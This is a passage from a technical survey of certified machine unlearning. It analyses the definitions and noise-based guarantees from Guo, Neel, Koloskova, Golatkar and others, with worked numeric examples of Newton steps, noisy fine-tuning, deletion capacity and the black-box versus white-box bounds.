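Baumhauer and colleagues' definition of weak unlearning belongs in the last row of the table. It compares the two models' distributions of logits over a random input, not their logits on each input. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely images, one of a cat and one of a dog. The retrained model labels both correctly, and the unlearned model swaps the two outputs. Both models output "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, so the definition is satisfied even though the unlearned model mislabels both images.

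Baumhauer and colleagues say their definition implicitly requires preserving accuracy on the remaining classes, but this example shows that it does not. Their experiments were stricter than the definition, because they trained a separate classifier on the outputs for each class to tell unlearned models from retrained ones. Such a classifier would detect the swap. Requiring the input and output together to have the same distribution could fix the definition.

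The definition that Mercuri and colleagues give also detects the swap, because it compares the output distributions for each input separately. But it doesn't cover how outputs for different inputs are correlated. Suppose a bank's model decides two borderline loan applications. Retraining produces a model that approves both or rejects both, with equal probability. Unlearning produces a model that approves exactly one of them, with equal probability for each. Each application has a 50% chance of approval under both procedures, so this counts as exact unlearning under the definition. Yet anyone who submits both applications can tell with certainty which procedure produced the model. Mercuri and colleagues attribute the approximate version of their definition to Guo and colleagues, whose own condition applies to the whole model and would rule this case out.

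The same problem can arise with any number of queries. Suppose there are 1,001 yes-or-no questions, and each model's answers are random except that the number of yes answers is always even for a retrained model and odd for an unlearned one. Any 1,000 of the answers look like independent coin flips under both procedures, but all 1,001 together reveal which procedure was used. This case is artificial, but it shows that a guarantee for 1,000 queries may not hold for 1,001.

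In differential privacy, an operator can add fresh noise to every answer. If each answer is protected at ε this way, n answers together are protected at nε. This rule does not apply to an ordinary unlearned model, because it draws its randomness once, during training and unlearning, and uses the same weights for every query. In the loan example, ε is zero for each query, but no finite ε is enough for the two queries together.

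An observer may also choose each question after seeing the previous answers. If δ = 0, a guarantee that covers every fixed list of n questions also covers this strategy, because each possible exchange is one such list with its answers. If δ is positive, the δ allowed for each list can add up across lists. A guarantee on all outputs jointly covers any strategy with the same ε and δ.

### Secret state and "perfect" unlearning

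The guarantees at the top of the table depend on what the company keeps for itself. After each request to add or delete data, Neel and colleagues' algorithm takes a few steps of gradient descent on the current data, then publishes the resulting parameters with noise added. The next update can start from the parameters with or without the noise.

Starting from the noise-free parameters is more efficient because they are closer to the next update's target. The company must then store them as *secret state*, which the guarantee does not cover. A thief who obtained them could find the kind of small leftover that the noise was meant to hide, like the weight of 0.001 in Guo and colleagues' regressor. If the algorithm instead starts from the published parameters, the company can discard the noise-free ones. Neel and colleagues call this *perfect* unlearning because it needs no secret state, though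 the guarantee still has a positive ε and δ. They achieve it for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, if each update has enough steps to recover from the previous noise. For losses that are merely convex, their techniques do not seem to give perfect unlearning with useful settings.

Both versions of the guarantee from Neel and colleagues are parameter-level. The version with secret state protects only what they call the "observable output", but that output is a parameter vector, a complete model whose weights anyone can read. The versions differ only in whether the guarantee also protects the company's stored state.

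Secret state can expose deleted data even if nobody steals it. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) proves that for every ε above zero, some procedure meets the guarantee with δ = 0 at each release but still reveals a deleted record to someone who watches enough later releases. For example, suppose a company secretly keeps a deleted patient's test result, positive or negative, and attaches one bit to every model it publishes. After retraining without the patient's record, the bit would be a fair coin flip, but after unlearning it matches the test result 54% of the time. Each release meets the guarantee with ε = 0.1, but a majority vote over 1,000 releases gives the right result more than 99% of the time.

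Chourasia and Shah therefore require deletion algorithms to keep no secret state that deleted records may have influenced. Later releases then depend only on the first model published after the deletion and on data that never included the deleted record. By the data-processing inequality, these releases can reveal nothing more about the record than that first model does, at least if later requests do not depend on earlier models.

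Their theorem shows that an algorithm with secret state can have such a leak, but it doesn't show that all of them do. In Neel and colleagues' method for strongly convex losses, each update moves the secret parameters closer to the best fit for the current data, so the influence of an old record should fade.

*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) extends the guarantee to everything a system stores after unlearning, including any saved examples or statistics. It also changes the reference, requiring the system to resemble one trained on a subset of the original data, chosen before any deletion request, minus the deleted records.

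Suppose a company trains on 1,000 records picked at random from a million and discards the rest. Ten of the 1,000 people then ask for deletion, and the company retrains on the other 990. This doesn't count as unlearning under the usual definition, because full retraining would draw a fresh sample of 1,000. Lu and colleagues accept it, since neither the model nor the stored records reveal anything about the ten people. Their guarantee covers an observer who sees the stored records as well as the model, but it does not imply the usual parameter-level guarantee, because the two use different references.

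### Do unlimited queries reveal as much as the weights?

Golatkar and colleagues leave open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could learn as much as one who reads the weights. They ask whether well-chosen inputs would always let the attacker infer the exact value of every weight. If so, an observer could compute the weights from the outputs. The earlier proof would then also work in reverse, making a guarantee on all outputs jointly equivalent to one on parameters.

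Querying a model does not always reveal its exact parameters. In the model a·b·x, for example, setting (a, b) to (1, 1) or (2, 0.5) gives the same output for every x. In larger networks, swapping two hidden units along with their connections also leaves every output unchanged. It is harder to tell whether ordinary training leaves information about the forget set in the weights that the outputs do not reveal.

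In the small model, how much the outputs reveal depends on what the attacker knows. Each gradient step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, by the same factor, so a² − b² stays almost constant when the steps are very small. An attacker who knows the starting weights therefore knows a² − b² and can learn a·b from a single query. These two values determine a and b, except that both signs could be reversed, so this attacker learns nearly as much from the outputs as from the weights. An attacker who doesn't know the starting weights can't do this calculation. The value of a² − b² is 0 for (1, 1) and 3.75 for (2, 0.5), so ordinary training with small steps could not produce both from the same start.

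Golatkar and colleagues point to evidence that attackers can build good copies of some deep networks from fairly few queries, at least when the models come from the same pretrained network. But a copy that behaves like the original can have different weights.

*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) studies a related question in differential privacy by comparing private training, which protects the parameters, with private prediction, which protects the answers to a limited number of queries. According to *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), known methods for private prediction need a training set that grows with the square root of the number of queries, so a hundred times as many queries require about ten times as much data.

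*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) proves that if a system answers unlimited queries using only its original training set, protecting its answers takes at least as much data as privately learning a model. Intuitively, anyone could use the protected answers to train a new model, which would then be protected too. But the new model may have different weights from the one behind the answers, so the theorem does not show whether an attacker could recover the original weights.

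## How is a guarantee on parameters proved, and what does it cost?

In most proofs, the algorithm moves the weights towards those that retraining would give, a theorem limits the remaining error, and random noise hides it. The earlier formula for Gaussian noise gives the amount of noise needed for a given limit, so the hard part is proving the limit. It has to hold for every forget set that the certificate covers, and the company must be able to calculate it without retraining. This works well for linear classifiers, but the known limits for neural networks are loose, so the noise has to be large.

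### A Newton step for linear classifiers

Guo and colleagues applied the recipe to classifiers such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Training minimises

loss(w) = Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2) · ‖w‖² + b · w

The sum runs over the n training examples, and ℓ measures the error on each one. The second term penalises large weights, with a strength set by λ. The last term contains the noise, a random vector b that the company draws once, before training. This term tilts the loss slightly in a random direction.

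Let w* be the trained weights. They minimise the loss, so its gradient there is zero. Deleting the last example removes that example's contribution to the gradient, v = ∇ℓ(w*; xₙ, yₙ) + λw*, and leaves a gradient of −v. The weights are now slightly off the new minimum. Newton's method estimates where that minimum lies from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move:

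w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹v

In least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so this step reaches the retrained optimum, with ε = 0 and no need for b. In logistic regression the curvature changes over the course of the step, so the step leaves a small gradient u, called the residual.

The size of the residual depends on two constants. C is the largest gradient that ℓ can have on any one example, and γ is the fastest rate at which the curvature of ℓ can change. The vector v has a length of at most 2C, and the penalty guarantees a curvature of at least λ(n − 1), so the step is no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)). Over such a step the Hessian changes by at most γ(n − 1) times the step's length, and the residual is at most this change times the length again:

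‖u‖ ≤ γ(n − 1) · [2C/(λ(n − 1))]² = 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1))

If no input vector is longer than 1, logistic regression has C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With λ = 0.01 and n − 1 = 100,000, the step is at most 0.002 long and the residual is at most 0.1.

A residual of 0.1 puts the weights within 0.0001 of the retrained optimum, but even an error this small can give the deleted example away. Someone who knows the retain set can take the published weights and calculate the gradient of the loss without its random term. For a retrained model the result is −b, and for an unlearned model it is u − b. If b were zero, any non-zero result would reveal the unlearned model. With a random b, the observer has to tell a random vector from one shifted by at most 0.1, which is the same problem as telling apart two nearby models under Gaussian noise. Guo and colleagues' theorem requires each component of b to have a standard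 deviation of

σ = 0.1 · √(2 ln(1.5/δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, the square root is about 4.88, so σ is about 0.49. The reference is a model retrained on the same kind of loss with a fresh b.

This noise does little damage because the curvature of the loss limits how far b can shift the optimum, to at most ‖b‖/(λn). With 784 inputs, one for each pixel in a standard image of a handwritten digit, b has a length of about 14 and moves the weights by at most 0.014.

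Much of the reduction in noise comes from the Newton step. If the company left the model unchanged, the remaining gradient could be as large as 2, and hiding it would take a σ of 9.8. The advantage of the Newton step grows with the training set, since a million examples would reduce the residual to 0.01 but leave the limit for an unchanged model at 2. The advantage shrinks quickly as λ decreases, though. At λ = 0.001 and 100,000 examples, the theorem's limit on the residual is 10, which is higher than the limit of 2 for an unchanged model.

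Guo and colleagues therefore use a second bound, which they calculate from the actual data and step. When they trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case one, though still far above the true residual. The examples that moved the weights most were oddly shaped digits, so the data of people with unusual records is the hardest to remove.

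### Repeated deletions

Each deletion starts from weights that already carry the previous residuals, so the errors can add up. After T deletions the bound is T times as large. In the worked example it is 0.1 after one deletion, 1 after ten and 10 after a hundred, and the noise needed for ε = 1 rises from 0.49 to 4.9 and then 49. Deleting ten examples in a single step gives a bound of about 10, instead of 1 for ten separate deletions. The method calculates the curvature only once for the whole batch, so the bound grows with the square of the number of examples deleted.

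The company must choose σ before training, without knowing how many requests will come. This choice limits how much total residual the noise can hide. The algorithm adds up the bounds on the residuals and, once the sum exceeds that limit, retrains from scratch with a new b.

This budget can be large. Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network already trained on a billion Instagram images. By accepting a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, they could make more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−4. One removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The certificate covers only the scene photographs, not the Instagram images, because the network that extracts the features never changes.

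If that network has also learned from data that people may want to delete, the company can train it with differential privacy and apply the Newton step to the last layer. The total ε is then the sum of the two parts' ε values. On photographs of house numbers, at an ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a fully private network.

Computing time limits the method to fairly small models. Inverting a Hessian for d weights takes on the order of d³ operations, and storing it means storing d² numbers, or a trillion for a million weights. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) reuses the original model's inverse for every request, which reduces the work per deletion to about d² operations. Its method also handles non-smooth penalties, such as those that push many weights to exactly zero.

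Certificates of this kind take the settings of the training algorithm as fixed. In practice, a company often picks λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out examples best. Suppose that including one unusual record changes the choice from 0.01 to 0.1. Full retraining without that record would choose 0.01, but the Newton step moves the weights towards the optimum for 0.1. The difference between the two sets of weights may be far larger than the noise. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the approximate unlearning algorithms known in 2022 all fail in this situation.

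### Gradient descent with noise

Neel and colleagues avoid both the Hessian and the growing error. Their algorithm starts from the current weights, takes a small number s of gradient descent steps on the retain set, and adds the same noise to the unlearned model and the retrained reference.

The proof needs a loss whose curvature lies between a minimum λ, above zero, and a maximum M. Each gradient step then shrinks the distance to the optimum by a factor of at least ρ = (M − λ)/(M + λ). It also needs a limit G on the gradient of any one example's loss, which ensures that deleting or adding a record moves the optimum by at most 4G/(λn), provided the dataset never falls below half its original size. The s steps shrink this displacement by ρ^s, together with whatever error the previous rounds left. Old errors therefore fade instead of piling up, and after any number of updates the published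 model's centre is within

Δ = (8G/(λn)) · ρ^s/(1 − ρ^s)

of the retrained model's centre. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, Neel and colleagues' theorem requires noise of about 4.9 times Δ.

The table gives the results for G = 1, λ = 0.01, M = 0.25 and n = 100,000, assuming no two allowed weight vectors are more than 10 apart. Each step reads the whole dataset once.

| Steps per deletion | Noise σ on each weight | Steps for full retraining | Saving in time |
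|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 117 | 12 times faster |
| 50 | 0.00073 | 157 | 3.1 times faster |
| 100 | 0.000013 | 207 | 2.1 times faster |

A few more unlearning steps greatly reduce the noise but also remove most of the advantage over retraining. Retraining takes about 107 more steps than unlearning, whatever the target, because gradient descent on such a loss converges quickly from any starting point. These figures are for the version that keeps the noise-free weights as secret state. The version without it needs somewhat more noise and more steps.

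If the loss has no minimum curvature, Neel and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to create one. The penalty makes the optimum less sensitive to single records, which reduces the noise needed, but it also moves the optimum away from the model the company wanted.

### Noisy fine-tuning of neural networks

Neither proof applies to neural networks. Their loss has many minima, and its curvature can be zero or negative, so a small change in the data may lead training to a distant solution. The earlier arguments therefore give no bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights.

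Koloskova and colleagues limit the distance between models by clipping, which shrinks the original weight vector to a length of at most B. Any two clipped models are then at most 2B apart, however the company trained them. The company could mask this distance by adding all the noise in one step, but with B = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, the noise on each weight would have a standard deviation of 9.7. That much noise would make the model useless, because its entire weight vector has a length of at most 1 after clipping.

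Their main method spreads the noise over T steps of fine-tuning on the retain set. Each step clips the gradient to a length of at most c, moves the weights by η times the clipped gradient and adds fresh noise. Two models that start 2B apart can drift a further 2ηc apart at each step, since their gradients may point in opposite directions. Without a penalty on the weights, the noise per step is

σ = 3 · √(ln(1/δ)) · (B + ηcT) / (ε√T)

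If the company sets ηcT equal to B, with B = 1 and the same ε and δ as before, σ is about 2 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 10,000. Noise from T independent steps adds up to σ√T, so the total is about 20 in both cases, roughly twice as much as when the noise is added all at once. However, training continues between the additions of noise and can repair some of the damage. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter but more complicated formula in practice.

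A second version clips the weights at every step, then adds noise. Clipping brings any two models within a fixed distance of each other, so adding noise multiplies the remaining δ by a constant factor below one. If the factor is one half, about 17 steps bring δ below 10^−5. The company can then fine-tune on the retain set without noise for as long as it likes. This phase doesn't use the forget set, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot weaken the guarantee.

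Neither version requires assumptions about the shape of the loss or how the company trained the original model. The reference is a retrained model that has gone through the same clipping and noise, so a model can meet the certificate even if its accuracy collapses, as it did in the earlier tests on a small network and on ViT-Tiny. Dolgova and Stich address this by adding the noise to one subspace of the weights at a time.

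The trade-off is severe in the settings that Sarmasarkar and colleagues used to audit the second version on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For ε = 1, they clipped the weight vector to a length of 0.2 and added noise with σ = 0.1 at each of 40 steps. In a network with a million weights, noise of that size has a length of about 100, which is 500 times the length of the clipped weight vector. With σ reduced to 0.001, the procedure needed 4,041 noisy steps and certified only ε = 100,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

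### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, use a checkpoint from training to limit the distance between the unlearned weights and the reference weights. During a training run of T steps, the company saves the weights K steps before the end. When a deletion request arrives, the algorithm returns to this checkpoint, takes K steps of gradient descent on the retain set and adds noise. The reference is a full run of T steps on the retain set from the same initial weights, with the same noise at the end.

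The two runs start together and drift apart slowly. If the forget set contains k of the n examples and no example's gradient is longer than G, removing them changes the average gradient by at most about 2kG/n. Each later step can stretch the existing gap by a factor of 1 + ηM, where η is the step size and M limits how quickly gradients change as the weights move. Mu and Klabjan obtain

σ = (2kG/(nM)) · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

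When the forget set is a negligible fraction of the data, h(K) is close to (1 + ηM)^T − (1 + ηM)^K. It falls to zero when K = T, because the algorithm then retrains from the beginning.

The formula assumes no minimum curvature, but h grows exponentially with the length of training. Over 1,000 steps with ηM = 0.01, rewinding 740 steps lowers h from about 21,000 to 19,400, so the company would do 74% of the work of retraining to reduce the noise by less than 8%. With ηM = 0.001, the same rewind lowers h from 1.7 to 0.62 and reduces the noise by 64%. The proof is therefore useful mainly for short or very smooth training runs.

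In their largest test, Mu and Klabjan used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, to label photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, then removed all the photographs of a few celebrities. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC on test images fell from 0.984 to 0.953 after a 74% rewind, but stayed at 0.984 after retraining without noise. For a smaller network that predicts the length of hospital stays, AUC stayed at 0.73.

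These results do not show how much performance a model loses at a particular ε. Mu and Klabjan gave every certified method in this comparison the same noise, σ = 0.01, instead of the amount that its proof requires. They also estimated G and M by sampling, although the theorem needs true upper limits, and they trained on batches of examples, although the theorem assumes the full dataset. In tests of the hospital model, performance improved as ε grew.

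They also treat a larger drop in performance on the forgotten faces as better unlearning. The unlearned model's AUC on these images fell to 0.900, while a model retrained without noise reached 0.946. The guarantee requires the two models to match, so an AUC below the retrained model's does not count as extra forgetting. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the noise, since performance on the retained faces fell too.

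Among these methods, only those for linear classifiers on top of a fixed network certify thousands of deletions at a small ε with a modest loss of accuracy. The largest whole networks tested have a few million to about 11 million weights, and in those tests either accuracy collapsed or the amount of noise was not derived from the proof. Large language models have billions of weights, and the same σ on a billion weights gives a noise vector about ten times as long as on 11 million.

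### How many deletions a model can absorb

Better algorithms can reduce these drawbacks only up to a limit. Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh measured this limit by deletion capacity, the largest number of examples an algorithm can unlearn before its expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by more than a chosen amount α.

Huang and Canonne settled the question for algorithms that store no information about the training data except the model. For convex losses whose gradients are bounded, they can handle on the order of

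nεα / √(d ln(1/δ))

deletions, where d is the number of weights, and for some losses no such algorithm can do better. A differentially private learner that ignores deletion requests already achieves this. In the worst case, an elaborate unlearning step therefore gains nothing over privacy from the start, unless it can use stored information. The proof uses a loss for which learning well amounts to estimating the averages of d yes-or-no attributes, a task that is known to be costly under differential privacy.

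An algorithm can delete more examples if it stores information besides the model. According to Suriyakumar and Wilson, Sekhari and colleagues proved that a Newton-type method, which stores the Hessian, can delete on the order of n√ε/(d ln(1/δ))^(1/4) examples with α fixed at 0.01, if the loss has a minimum curvature. If we ignore the unknown constants and the factor α, the limits for a million examples, 10,000 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5 are about 54,000 deletions for the Newton-type method and 2,900 for the best algorithm that stores only the model. These figures show how the limits scale, not how many examples could be deleted from a real model. With a hundred times as many weights, the first figure would fall by a factor of about 3 and the second by a factor of 10.

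The capacity is limited even with full access to the retain set. For some losses it is at most a fixed fraction of n, which is unsurprising, since a model retrained on too few examples also performs poorly.

### Fitting the noise to the retained data

In March 2026, Heinzler and colleagues showed that many certificates use more noise than they need. Methods borrowed from differential privacy set the noise by *global sensitivity*, the largest change that adding or removing a given number of records could cause in any dataset. Certified unlearning compares two models that share the same retain set R, so the noise can instead be set by the *retain sensitivity* of R, the largest change that adding any forget set of the permitted size to R could cause.

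The median shows how different these can be. Suppose a company publishes the median of 1,001 incomes between 0 and 1,000,000 euros, and the incomes near the middle are 100 euros apart. One extra record can move this median by at most 50 euros. In the worst dataset, where about half the incomes are 0 and the rest are 1,000,000, one extra record could move the median by 500,000 euros.

Differential privacy does not allow the smaller figure, because the amount of noise would depend on the data and could reveal which dataset the company used. In unlearning, the unlearned and retrained models have the same R, so they receive the same amount of noise, which reveals nothing about the forget set. Gaussian noise cannot be much smaller than this, because if it fails to cover the worst forget set, a statistical test can detect that case.

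For a model with a penalty of strength λ, the worst-case proofs assume that the loss has a curvature of only λ. The curvature on the retained data is often higher. If its minimum is λ_R, the noise needed for an unchanged model falls by a factor of λ_R/λ, and the noise needed after a Newton step falls by the cube of that ratio. A curvature of 0.1 instead of 0.01 would reduce the noise after a Newton step a thousandfold. In tests on handwritten digits with a small λ, classifiers with the usual noise had an accuracy close to that of guessing, while those with noise fitted to the retained data came close to the accuracy of retraining.

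Heinzler and colleagues got these results after compressing the images to between 15 and 50 dimensions, which gave the data enough curvature in every direction. They do not say how to calculate retain sensitivity efficiently, and their theorem assumes that the algorithm has the entire retain set. The noise may also reveal something about the people whose data remain, whom the certificate does not cover.

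Retain sensitivity also helps companies that already use differential privacy. In the earlier example, a private algorithm had ε = 5 for a group of fifty people. If the retain sensitivity for fifty records is a tenth of the global sensitivity, the same model satisfies the unlearning guarantee with ε = 0.5, so the company can leave it unchanged.

### Unlearning without the retained data

Sometimes the company no longer has the retain set, perhaps because a storage limit or privacy rule forced it to delete the original data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed et al., 2025) replaces the retain set with a similar surrogate dataset. The method estimates the Hessian from the surrogate, takes a Newton step and adds noise that grows with the distance between the two data distributions. The distance is total variation, the largest difference in any event's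 probability under the two distributions.

The surrogate has to be very similar to the original data. If it is the same size, the total variation distance between the two is 0.1, and the curvature and training-set size are those of the logistic-regression example, then Basaran and colleagues' bound on the error after one deletion is about 0.005. The unchanged model is already within about 0.001 of the retrained one, so the step only helps to certify deletion if the distance is below about 0.02. A company without the original data cannot measure this distance. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the model and the surrogate, and acknowledge that the guarantee is then weaker.

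*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, October 2026) considers the harder case in which the algorithm receives only the trained model and the examples to forget. It proves that no such algorithm can work for some standard learners. For example, a learner might place its threshold at the smallest positive example. It would then learn a threshold of 3 both from a dataset with positive examples at 3, 4 and 95 and from one with positive examples at 3, 90 and 95. If the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives a threshold of 4 on the first dataset and 90 on the second. A forget-only algorithm receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it must give the same distribution of answers, which cannot match retraining in both.

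Suppose the reference adds a little noise but still lands near the correct threshold 99% of the time. The forget-only algorithm cannot land near 4 more than half the time and also land near 90 more than half the time, so for at least one dataset it misses at least 50% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference. With δ = 0, this requires e^ε to be at least 50, so ε must be at least 3.9. Less noise in the reference raises this minimum.

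A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and its retrained solutions can be arbitrarily far apart. Radić and colleagues prove that if the reference must stay close to the retrained model, no finite ε covers all datasets for this learner, even for a single deletion. Their proof does not apply to a differentially private learner, because the learner's noise makes the retrained distributions overlap. Huang and Canonne's algorithm can therefore ignore deletion requests and still satisfy the guarantee.

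Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information about its training data a model would have to store. For thresholds on a scale of 1,024,000 values, with 1,000 training examples and up to 500 deletions, the ordinary threshold contains 10 bits of information about the data on the datasets in their proof, but nearly exact forget-only unlearning requires about 5,000 bits.

Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, can need memory beyond its weights to delete an example, even when those weights are all zero. Suppose each example belongs to one category and has a label of +1 or −1, and the labels in every category cancel out. Each category's weight is the sum of its labels divided by the sum of the penalty and its number of examples, so every weight is zero. With a penalty of 1, deleting a +1 should change the weight to −0.5 in a category of two examples, but to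 −0.25 in a category of four. Both categories have a weight of zero before the deletion, so the weights alone are not enough to compute the correct update.

Despite these results, a forget-only method may still work if the model is stable, the particular request is easy, or the model stores enough information to work out the retrained answer. For example, a threshold learner that kept its 501 smallest positive examples could find the right threshold after any 500 deletions. But anyone who could read that model could also read the records of people who might later ask for deletion.

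## How is a guarantee on final activations obtained?

Any guarantee on the parameters also applies to the final activations, by the data-processing inequality. Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning therefore provides both guarantees, but it requires all the noise needed for the one on the parameters. Other methods target the final activations directly and use less noise or none.

### Why the outputs are an easier target

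Golatkar and colleagues argue for this using the null space, where training on the forget set can move the weights without changing any output. A company has to undo this movement or cover it with noise to hide it from someone who reads the weights, but can leave it alone if that person sees only outputs, since they can't detect it.

The outputs also have fewer dimensions than the weights. A difference in any of ResNet-18's 11 million weights could reveal the forget set, whereas an observer who submits ten images to a ten-class version of the network sees only 100 numbers.

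The company still has to estimate the retrained model's outputs without training that model. The methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Linear filtration

*Linear filtration*, Baumhauer and colleagues' method for removing a class, works on any classifier whose last layer multiplies a list of features by a weight matrix W to get the logits. Suppose a model recognises airplanes, birds and ships, and the company has to remove the airplane class.

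1. The company runs some images of each class through the model and averages their logits. Say the averages, in the order airplane, bird, ship, are (6, 1, −1) for airplane images, (0, 5, −1) for birds and (0, −1, 5) for ships. These are the columns of a matrix A.
2. It drops the airplane logit from each column, which leaves (1, −1), (5, −1) and (−1, 5).
3. It replaces the airplane column with the logits that airplane images should get from now on. The main version of the method, *normalisation*, shifts the column so that its mean equals that of the other columns. Here the mean has to rise from 0 to 2, so (1, −1) becomes (3, 1). Call the new matrix B.
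4. It computes the filter matrix G = BA⁻¹, which turns each old average into the new one. In this example, G adds a third of the airplane logit to each of the other two logits.
5. It replaces W with GW and deletes W. The filter is now part of the last layer, and the company no longer needs the original classifier.

Step 3 relies on a guess about retrained models. Baumhauer and colleagues expect the remaining logits of an airplane image to be in natural proportion to each other but unnaturally low overall, because the original model had a separate output for airplanes.

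The method needs no training. With ten images per class to estimate the averages, it worked almost as well as with 1,000.

To test it, Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 models on all the data and filtered them, then trained another 100 without the removed class. They recorded the logits of all 200 models on test images. For each class, they trained a classifier to tell filtered models from retrained ones, using the logits from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each kind. They report its *advantage*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The table gives the results for a nearest-neighbour classifier on images of the removed classes.

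| Data | Removed | Advantage after cutting out the output | Advantage after normalisation | Accuracy after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplanes | 0.609 | 0.146 | 57% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Zeros | 0.593 | 0.327 | 66% |
| AT&T Faces | 4 of 40 people | 0.467 | 0.381 | 69% |

The improvement is large on CIFAR-10 but small on faces, the kind of data the method is intended for. On the nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes, the advantage rose slightly, from 0.115 to 0.148.

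These figures measure similarity in an experiment and don't establish how well other observers could do. If δ is zero, an accuracy of 57% implies that ε is at least about 0.3, but it gives no upper limit on ε. The classifier received one image's logits at a time, and an observer who combined the logits of many images might do better. Baumhauer and colleagues call the method a heuristic.

They also report that normalisation changed no predicted label on CIFAR-10 compared with cutting out the airplane output. This is because step 3 shifts every entry of the airplane column by the same amount, so the filter adds the same number to all the remaining logits of any given image. If an airplane image has logits of (9, 2, 0), cutting out the first leaves (2, 0), while the filter gives (5, 3). In both cases the bird logit leads by 2, and softmax gives birds a probability of 88%. Normalisation therefore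 helps only against an observer who sees raw logits, since the probabilities are the same as when the output is cut out.

### Where a retrained model sends the removed class

Removing a class's logit before applying softmax has the same effect as deleting the class's probability and scaling up the others in proportion. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found that models retrained without the class don't follow this pattern. A network trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles tends to label them as trucks, and it favors similar classes much more than proportional scaling predicts.

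They therefore tilt the scaled probabilities by multiplying each one by e^(βs), where s measures how similar the class is to the removed one and β sets the strength of the tilt. They calculate s from the last layer's weights and set β to 10. If scaling gives trucks 60% and ships 40%, and their similarities to automobiles are 0.3 and 0.1, the tilt raises trucks to 92%. They then fine-tune the network towards these probabilities on the forget set, while training it as usual on the retain set.

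In one test, a simple classifier that used only the truck logit labelled 90.1% of automobile images as trucks when the logits came from retrained models, compared with 83.6% for the tilted method and between 6.5% and 76.7% for ten other unlearning methods. A stronger attack still distinguished the tilted models from retrained ones 71% of the time, only slightly less than the 73% for a fine-tuning baseline. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that a moderate tilt brings the outputs closer to the retrained model's than scaling does, provided that retrained models favour similar classes, but they do not prove how close the outputs get.

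### Scrubbing a linearised network

Golatkar and colleagues' method applies to networks fine-tuned from a pretrained one, and it can remove any set of examples. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so each output is roughly a linear function of the weights over that range. For a linear model, a formula gives the weights at the end of training. The method computes these weights once for all the data and once for the retain set, then adds the difference to the network's actual weights.

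For example, a model might have two weights that both start at zero. The retained example has inputs (1, 0) and a target of 1, and the example to forget has inputs (1, 1) and a target of 3. Training on both gives weights of (1, 2). Training on the retained example alone gives (1, 0), because that example cannot change the second weight. The shift is therefore (0, −2), which leaves the output on the retained example at 1. In the linearised network, the shift also moves the weights only in directions that do not affect the outputs on retained examples.

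A Newton step is unreliable when a network has more weights than training examples, because the Hessian of the loss may have no inverse and the curvature doesn't determine where in the null space retraining would end. The linearised calculation does determine this, because it also uses the starting point. Its main error is that linearised training moves the weights less far than real training does, so Golatkar and colleagues lengthen the shift with a geometric correction.

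The last step adds Gaussian noise to the weights to mask the remaining errors. The noise is largest in the directions that matter least for the retained data, which limits the loss of accuracy.

### The white-box and black-box bounds

Golatkar and colleagues derive one bound on how much information about the forget set the weights contain, and another for the outputs on a list of queries x:

Weights (white-box): Δwᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ Δw + d(Σ, Σ₀)

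Outputs (black-box): Δfᵀ Σ′ₓ⁻¹ Δf + d(Σₓ, Σ′ₓ)

Each bound is the average of its expression over forget sets and training runs. Δw is the gap between the scrubbed and retrained weights before noise, and Δf is the resulting gap in the outputs. Σ and Σ₀ describe the noise on the scrubbed and the retrained weights, while Σₓ and Σ′ₓ describe the noise that each causes in the outputs. The function d measures the mismatch between the two kinds of noise:

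d(Σ, Σ₀) = tr(ΣΣ₀⁻¹) − ln det(ΣΣ₀⁻¹) − k

Here k is the number of dimensions. The main text of the paper has a plus sign before the logarithm, but the proof has the correct minus sign. The results are in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. Golatkar and colleagues leave out a factor of one half, so both bounds are twice as large as necessary.

The first term compares the gap with the noise that hides it. For example, two models might each output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights that differ by (0.30, −0.28) and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight. The second term is then zero because both models have the same noise level.

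| What the observer sees | Gap | First term | Observer's best accuracy at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights | (0.30, −0.28) | 16.84 | 98% |
| Output for the query (1, 1) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 53% |
| Output for the query (1, −1) | 0.58 | 16.82 | 98% |

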